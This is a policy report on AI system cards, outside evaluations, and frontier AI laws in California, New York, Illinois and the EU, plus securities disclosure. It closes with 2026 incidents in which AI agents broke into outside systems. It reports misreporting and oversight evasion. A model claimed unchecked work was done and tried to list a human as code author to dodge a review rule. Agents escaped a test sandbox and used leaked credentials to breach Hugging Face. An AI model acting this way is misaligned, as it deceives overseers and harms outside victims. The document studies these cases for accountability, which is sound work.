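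A developer judges its models against its own safety framework, so a vague framework weakens every claim that relies on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

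| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues object to thresholds that depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and Anthropic's use of "low" has the same weakness. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider", which left them room to decide later, even about pausing development.

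Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had promised in writing. A company may do more or less than it promises, so a low score does not show that it is careless. The scores are from December 2025, and some of the frameworks have changed since then. Anthropic's June 2026 card applies version 3.3 of its framework, whose threshold for automated AI research differs from version 2.2's.

### Longer cards

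System cards have grown quickly. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the previous model's card. The Mythos Preview card had 244, and the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more than 300.

The extra pages help readers who know what to look for. In *System Card*, Willison (2025) picked out the 120-page card's comparison of two models on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Without safeguards, Opus 4 stopped 71% of these attacks, slightly fewer than the older Sonnet 3.7, which stopped 74%. With safeguards, Opus 4 stopped 89%, but Willison pointed out that even 99% would be a failing grade in application security. Anthropic might well have left the unflattering comparison with its older model out of a shorter card.

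But even regular readers struggle to keep up. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of one system card, introduces it as "Another Week Another Giant System Card" and skims whatever had not changed much since the last three. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reviews another card of over 200 pages and advises confused readers to ask the AI models Opus, Sol or Fable, the last of which is one of the two models under review.

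Shortening the cards would make them easier to read but harder to check. It would be better to tell readers what has changed, as Anthropic already does in part. It explains how each new model affects the conclusions of its latest risk report, and it lists later corrections at the front of the card. When it adopted new measures for its biological design test, it also kept reporting the old ones so that readers could still compare models. If every developer did this, a reader could learn a good deal from a 300-page card in an afternoon.

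### What access adds

Readers of even a long card depend on the developer to describe its tests accurately. External reviewers can check some of this themselves, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which covers the danger that Anthropic's models might undermine the people and systems around them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR "pre-existing internal materials" and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. Pre-existing materials are especially useful to a reviewer because staff did not write them to support the report.

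Other reviews have varied a great deal in what the reviewers could see:

| Reviewer and question | Access | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR: can Mythos 5 automate AI research? | Use of a pre-release version, background information and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic | Probably not for frontier projects lasting several weeks |
| UK AISI: can Mythos 5 attack computer networks? | Early versions of the model | Yes, if they are small and weakly defended and it is already inside; about as capable as Mythos Preview |
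| UK AISI: how strong are Fable 5's cyber safeguards? | The launch version of the safeguards | Testers got partly round them within hours, and further in about two more days |
| UK AISI: does Mythos 5 sabotage safety research? | A pre-release version, its full reasoning and technical data that customers do not get | Not unprompted, but it continued existing sabotage more often than earlier models |
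| David Rein of METR: how secure is Anthropic's internal monitoring? | Three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems | Several new vulnerabilities |

METR drew a cautious conclusion about Mythos 5 because it had limited access. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic accurately described the findings as consistent with its own view, but METR had relied partly on evidence that Anthropic supplied.

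The findings on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the table come from Anthropic's card, which contains an excerpt from METR's report and the conclusions that AISI shared. Anthropic does not explain in those passages who chose the text, whether the reviewers were free to publish more or whether it could have vetoed anything. It did print findings that it probably did not welcome. Still, readers who see a review only through the developer depend on the developer to report it accurately. A day after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to correct its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report.

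Governments can also withhold results. Since February 2024, Anthropic has left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In the passage Willison quotes from the 2025 card, Anthropic says the agency gives it only high-level results and guidance, which Anthropic does not publish.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within the company. The pledges are only weeks old, and the closest precedent is Rein's three-week visit to Anthropic, which suggests that people with access to internal systems can find weaknesses a company has missed. Embedded evaluators will be more useful to the public if they can choose what to examine and publish their conclusions without the company's approval. If the company can edit the conclusions or end the arrangement when it dislikes them, readers will learn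 little more than they do from excerpts in a system card.

### Models at work inside the company

Outsiders know least about internal deployment. There are no customers to notice problems, and a company can use a model for months before it publishes a card. During that time, the model may be writing the company's code, running its safety tests or producing training data for the next model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model in that role could distort safety research or poison its successor's training data. Their warning also covers publicly available models that the company uses for such sensitive work.

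In the June card, Anthropic also draws on internal use to conclude that Mythos 5 cannot yet automate AI research. Its main evidence is that staff who have used the model every day do not find it close to replacing them, especially senior staff. Automated tests no longer help because recent models beat the best human results on all but one. Anthropic also relies on internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, but for competitive reasons it has published only some of these.

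Charnock and colleagues propose that developers answer questions in four categories. They also consider why a company might not want to.

| Category | Sample questions | Reasons for reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in fields such as cyber offence? What share of the computing power for running models internally do they use? | The answers may reveal research strategy and push rivals to go faster |
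| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Rivals may learn new methods, and the public may not like the answers |
| Safety mitigations | How does the company monitor its models? Has it tested whether they can fool the monitors? | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn how to avoid detection |
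| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? What will it do if a model behaves in a worrying way? | The answers may expose weak procedures |

If a company will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four points: how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply to them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and which behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond. They want a report at least every 90 days, and sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. Since internal use continues between releases, they prefer a separate report over an added section in the system card. The company would publish a summary and share the sensitive details only with regulators and trusted reviewers.

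The objection about governance is the hardest to answer. A company that must publish whatever it finds may decide to investigate less thoroughly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep some findings confidential, which would make companies more willing to cooperate but would require the public to rely on the reviewers' judgment.

The June card shows how informative this kind of disclosure can be. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 inside the company. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it was not, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, an employee had asked it to merge a change to the company's code. Anthropic requires two approvals for code written by an AI agent, so the model tried to record the human as the author, which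 would have reduced the requirement to one approval, but a permission check stopped it.

This incident reveals more about Anthropic's review process than a description of the policy would. The counts are less certain because Anthropic used Claude to find the problems. The company had a reason to publish these failures, since they support its claim that the model cannot replace its researchers. A standard list of questions would make it harder for developers to leave out less convenient failures.

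A company could still give false answers. Charnock and colleagues think the temptation is weak, because a written statement can be used against a company that is found to have misled people. That holds only if somebody finds out, which is less likely when all the evidence is inside the company. They therefore also want stronger outside checks, and cite a 2026 METR risk report, the first assessment of internal deployment to cover several companies. For that report, METR got access to the strongest in-house models at four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

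### What disclosure has changed

The clearest improvements to safeguards have followed private access. Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, attack non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several kinds of weakness, and Charnock and colleagues report that the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also describe what Rein found at Anthropic, but not how the company responded.

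Publication probably led Anthropic to change a safeguard in June 2026. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help with AI research, which angered developers and researchers. The system card disclosed these limits from the start. A commenter in an online discussion, *System Card*, quoted the original text, including the statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Simula calls this a covert safeguard, although anyone who read the 300-page card could have known about it. By 11 June, two days after publication, Anthropic had made the safeguard visible and revised the card. The timing suggests that criticism prompted the change, but Anthropic's list of changes gives no reason, and the company was also concerned about how the first version affected the model's welfare.

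Publication seems to have made at least one model worse. Anthropic had released transcripts from an experiment in which a model behaved deceptively, and these ended up in the training data for Claude Opus 4. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of the deceptive AI in the transcripts. Willison reports that Anthropic largely removed the behaviour with further training. Anthropic also began adding markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from future training data.

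Other findings informed readers but had no visible effect on the product. Anthropic published the result of AISI's sabotage test but did not consider the behaviour actively dangerous, because the testers had supplied the beginning of the sabotage themselves. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its published estimate of alignment risk did not stop it from releasing Fable 5.1.

There is little sign that outside scrutiny of this kind has delayed a release. AISI had already partly bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards and was still testing them when Anthropic launched the model and published the interim findings. Simula reports that the US government later issued an emergency export-control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic complied by shutting both models down for everyone. The order cited national security, and Simula does not connect it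 to anything in the system card.

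## What the law makes developers tell governments, the public and investors

A reader who finds a gap in a system card can write about it but cannot make the developer fill it. Holding a developer to account requires a duty, or at least a promise, specific enough to be broken. The developer must then state what it has done to meet it, someone must check that statement against the facts, and the developer must face a consequence if the two do not match. Restaurant hygiene works this way. The kitchen has to follow a code and log its fridge temperatures, an inspector visits unannounced, and the council can fine the owner or close the restaurant. Diners would have to trust the log if nobody inspected the kitchen, and the owner could ignore the inspector if the council had no power to impose penalties.

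For years frontier developers made promises and statements that no official checked. In 2025 California enacted the first American law to change this. New York and Illinois have followed with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has had rules for the largest models since August 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus centred on safety frameworks that developers must publish and put into practice. The laws differ most in who checks what developers say and what happens after the check.

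### Who has duties under SB 53

SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. After the veto, Newsom asked for the study by Bommasani and colleagues, and legislators based SB 53 on its recommendations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) runs to 16 pages, several of which are about an unrelated public computing cluster. The law came into force in January 2026.

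The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days to reach that total. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties fall only on large developers.

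Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers meet the law's definitions, because the biggest developers are also the most secretive about computing power. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions, though it cannot change them itself. It must consider whether people other than the developer could verify them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, and that the revenue threshold was previously $100 million. Because revenue is counted for the previous year, a new company with large investments but no sales could train an enormous model and still have only the lighter duties.

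### What the public gets

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. These include how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

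The statute contains no thresholds or tests of its own. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The state therefore holds each company to a framework that the company writes and can change. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new text with a justification. During those 30 days, the published version may contain rules that the company no longer follows. Anyone investigating a release in that period would need to know exactly when the company adopted each version.

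Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report needs only a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

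"Deploy" means making the model available to any third party for use, so a launch to a few chosen customers counts unless the launch is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break the law today, if the model was above the computing threshold. But a developer only has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so if the framework calls for few, the summary will be short. SB 53 comes close to imposing the duty to test that would make silence suspicious, but it lets the company choose the tests.

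The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

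### What goes only to the state

Developers need not publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally, but a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office may show these summaries only to staff with a specific need to see them, and they are exempt from California's public-records law. An earlier draft would have made the assessments public. According to the committee, legislators changed this to meet opponents' concerns.

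The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. The statute defines four kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

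The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

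These definitions leave out many incidents that most people would call serious. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft as such until somebody got hurt. Anthropic's own legislative proposal lists theft of weights as an incident. An autonomous cyberattack that cost its victims $900 million but injured no one would not have to be reported either, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. That item is the only one that covers near misses. According to the committee's analysis, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The statute's chapter on whistleblower protection has a wider definition, under which property damage from stolen weights is enough.

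A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

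The public will see these reports only in summary. Starting in 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. This could be valuable for safety, because a rise in one kind of deception across several companies would be a warning to all of them. It does little for accountability, because a customer who reads that there were six incidents last year cannot find out which company was responsible or ask it to explain. Officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

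Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. For the smallest company that counts as large, that is about 18 hours of revenue. The total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counts violations, which nobody knows yet. The committee reports that an earlier maximum was $10 million, and that legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignores its duties faces no fine under it.

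Measured against the hygiene inspection, SB 53 is good at producing public statements and gives them some legal weight, but it is weakest on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must read the incident reports developers submit, but the law provides for no inspections to find incidents they did not report.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was at first stricter than California's law but became more like it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes. The consultancy KPMG notes that many of those changes were meant to match California's provisions, and that the final version followed on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the clause on deceptive models is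 now practically identical to California's.

New York's law still differs from California's in two ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary of the law, adds that the 72 hours start when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay reporting until its internal inquiry is finished. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state. The office can make rules, and could use them to require follow-up reports after an incident. This power may matter more than anything in the statute, since rules can change faster than laws. The office's anonymised yearly reports begin in 2028.

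Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), no other American jurisdiction does this. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was removed during months of negotiation in which industry had a strong influence.

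Under Illinois law, developers must file a disclosure with the state from January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers will regularly send summaries of risk from internal use to the state's emergency management agency, and will report incidents within 72 hours to both that agency and the Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, and these rules will determine how useful the audits are.

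The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act in another way.

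Under the Code, a developer sends the AI Office its full safety framework and, for each model, a report on the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm, from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property. Developers have five days to report a breach that lets someone take the weights, even if nobody was hurt. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Its power to fine these companies began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

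| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; report at each release with summarised test results | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 15 days | The Attorney General, if something prompts an investigation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and release report, close to California's | Incidents within 72 hours; further filings if the new office requires them | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
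| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Safety framework; release report; audit results as the act provides | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | An independent auditor every year from 2028; the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice, in stages since August 2025 | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model reports; technical documents; incidents within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models; external evaluators in many cases | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |

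New York's penalties come from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), which reported them at the first signing. Illinois's penalties come from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, which adds that only the state's Attorney General can enforce them. Private citizens cannot sue under New York's act either.

The EU has the strongest checks and the largest fines, but its system depends on documents that most people will never read. Californians can look up a developer's framework and argue in public that the company broke it, while Europeans may have to rely on the AI Office to notice a breach. Developers that operate in both places must satisfy both systems, so Europeans can also read the Californian documents, and EU officials can compare them with the confidential versions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone makes these comparisons systematically.

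Federal law could change much of this. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to override state AI laws. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. It also lets a developer meet the incident-reporting rules by complying with an equivalent federal standard that California has approved.

### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project then accused the company of breaking that framework. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards for a model at this level, in case it deceived people, sabotaged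 safety research or hid what it could do. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify it.

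The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove its claim about autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped international benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also thought that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

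Public disclosure allowed the Midas Project to compare a published promise with a published account of a release and find a possible mismatch within days. The group could not determine whether the mismatch was real, because only OpenAI had the evidence on how autonomous the model was. Settling that would take an official with the power to demand records, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

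The statute's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, which is a separate violation. OpenAI could have sincerely believed its reading of its framework and still be liable if a judge read it differently, although its sincerity would probably reduce the penalty.

California then opened a much larger investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), an announcement from early October, describes a formal investigation of the break-in and a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. A subpoena is a real check because the company must answer questions it did not choose. But California issued this one only after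 the break-in was public, and the announcement does not accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 or any other particular law. A state official had told legislators in August that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

Older consumer-protection and data-privacy laws may prove more useful, because they do not require 50 casualties or depend on what a company promised in its framework. A coalition of attorneys general has written to OpenAI about the same events, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to possible violations of these laws.

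Ordinary compliance is also in doubt. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that examined SB 53, told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it. If she does not know, legislators have learned little so far from the confidential half of the system. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has proposed a duty to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such behaviour closely resembles what happened at Hugging Face.

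### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why supporters of these laws would let companies write their own frameworks. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report calls this an evidence dilemma, and SB 53 is meant to ease it by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the claims, and later laws can build on what they learn.

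For example, if California had required specific biological tests in 2023, it might well have chosen multiple-choice questions about virology, which today's models would pass easily. Companies would then have had to keep reporting scores that no longer meant anything. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The institute generally favours free markets, so the approach has support beyond AI safety campaigners.

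Critics attack both halves of the slogan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group made this argument before the law took effect, and it has held up well. A watchdog raised the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, and the subpoena followed a break-in already in the news. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) blames technology industry lobbying for weakening the bill.

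The other complaint is that SB 53 lets companies choose their own standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Stelling and colleagues gave companies' frameworks poor scores, which suggests that this is a low standard. Fining companies for breaking their frameworks also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer promises too vague to break.

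Audits would address only the complaint about checking. The NYU centre describes the Illinois audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards, so a developer with a vague framework could pass every year. To fix weak standards, a state would have to set minimum content for frameworks or let an official reject poor ones, which is closer to what the EU does. The counterargument about outdated tests is much weaker against such a rule, because a state could require every threshold to be measurable and a named officer to sign off each release without choosing the test.

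Singer and colleagues say that even with SB 53, California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, better assurance that information on serious incidents reaches the government, and a response to AI that automates AI research. Their report focuses more on how to make the law work than on whether it does. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who both worked on the report, also worked on the California study that the phrase "trust but verify" comes from. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. Such ties are to be expected in a small field, and Carnegie discloses the moves, but readers may want a second opinion from someone who did not help to design the approach.

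So far, governments largely have to trust what developers disclose, because most of the means of verifying it are not yet in place. That could change quickly, since New York's office opens in January 2027 and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028, but companies will release several more generations of models in the meantime.

### What investors are told

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois SB 315 to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors, rather than officials, to judge whether a company is a good investment. The comparison is apt, but securities law has checks and consequences, developed over about ninety years, that the AI laws lack.

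Frontier developers are now coming under both. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, made a securities filing on 26 October 2026 in which 93 of the 335 pages are about risk. Federal rules require a company offering shares to describe the material factors that make the investment risky, and to add a short summary if that discussion is longer than 15 pages.

Liability is a large part of the reason for this length. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material untruth or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to show that the company lied or was careless. Directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they investigated properly and had good reason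 to believe the text. Damages depend mainly on how far the shares have fallen, and cannot exceed the price at which the company offered them.

Section 11 is stronger than SB 53 in each of these respects. It holds a company liable for a false statement even if the statement was a good-faith mistake, which SB 53 excuses. Thousands of shareholders can sue under section 11, whereas only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. Bankers and directors may have to pay damages themselves, so they have a strong reason to ask hard questions before the document is published.

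Once a company's shares are trading, investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5 over misleading public statements outside its filings, if they can prove intent or recklessness. Those statements could include a system card, even though it isn't written for investors. If a developer wrote that its safeguards had held in testing while knowing that they had failed, and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders might have a case.

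An earlier case about Google shows how this can work. In 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, continued to tell investors in quarterly reports that the risks to its business had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, because warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million, without admitting wrongdoing. By comparison, California can claim at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. A developer could face a similar lawsuit if it warned investors that its models "could" escape its control when its incident log showed that they already had.

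Still, warning investors protects a company from lawsuits, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The 93 pages on risk therefore don't show how dangerous Anthropic's models are, or even how candid the company is. Such a list seldom gives probabilities, and it may give the loss of a large customer as much space as a disaster. A risk report is more useful to someone worried about safety because it has to include a conclusion about how large the risk is.

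The two kinds of document also cover different losses. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance this year of causing $10 trillion of damage, mostly to people with no connection to the company. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million, or 0.1% of the company's value. The expected loss to everyone else is around $10 billion, twenty times as much. An investor could reasonably worry more about a rival's price cut, even though most people would consider a danger of that size the most important fact about the company.

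California's SB 53 also separates investors' losses from other harm. Under the law, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property, so a model could wipe out its developer's entire market value without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it. A securities suit compensates people who lost money on shares, so someone injured by the model would get nothing from it unless they owned shares too.

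The interests of investors and the public are sometimes directly opposed. If a developer holds back a profitable model for three months because a test went badly, its shareholders lose out, but everybody else may well benefit. A careful filing would list the chance of such delays as a risk, whereas someone checking safety would be more concerned if the company had ruled them out.

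## How the accidents of 2026 became known

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. In the two cases with the fullest public accounts, both involving OpenAI, the agents met an obstacle during a test and found an illegitimate way round it. Nobody had told them to attack the victim. Somebody then had to notice the intrusion, tell the victim and tell the public, and the time this took is a fair measure of how well disclosure works when a company has bad news.

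| Case | Event | Developer found out | Victim or government told | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, with the culprit unknown; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days from the first compromise to OpenAI's notice, 10 to its publication |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September by the Australian government | 84 days to notice, 98 to publication |
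| OpenAI agent, New South Wales government | Around 1 October | – | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | About 2 days to notice |
| OpenAI agents, German website | Spring | – | – | Early September by the press | More than two months to publication |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July by Anthropic | Three to four months to publication for the earliest |
| Meta | – | – | – | 5 August by Meta | – |
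| Google | May | – | – | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | Three to five months to confirmation |

### Two companies, one intruder

Hugging Face hosts datasets, including some that developers use to test their models. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Its main link to the outside was Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages. The models broke out through Artifactory, found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face's production systems.

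Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system was the intruder, that the company had told law enforcement, and that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

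On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents attacking the company's own research network. OpenAI's technical report describes those attacks as separate from the chain of events that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. But staff who followed up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found a clue pointing to OpenAI, the name of the company's Artifactory server.

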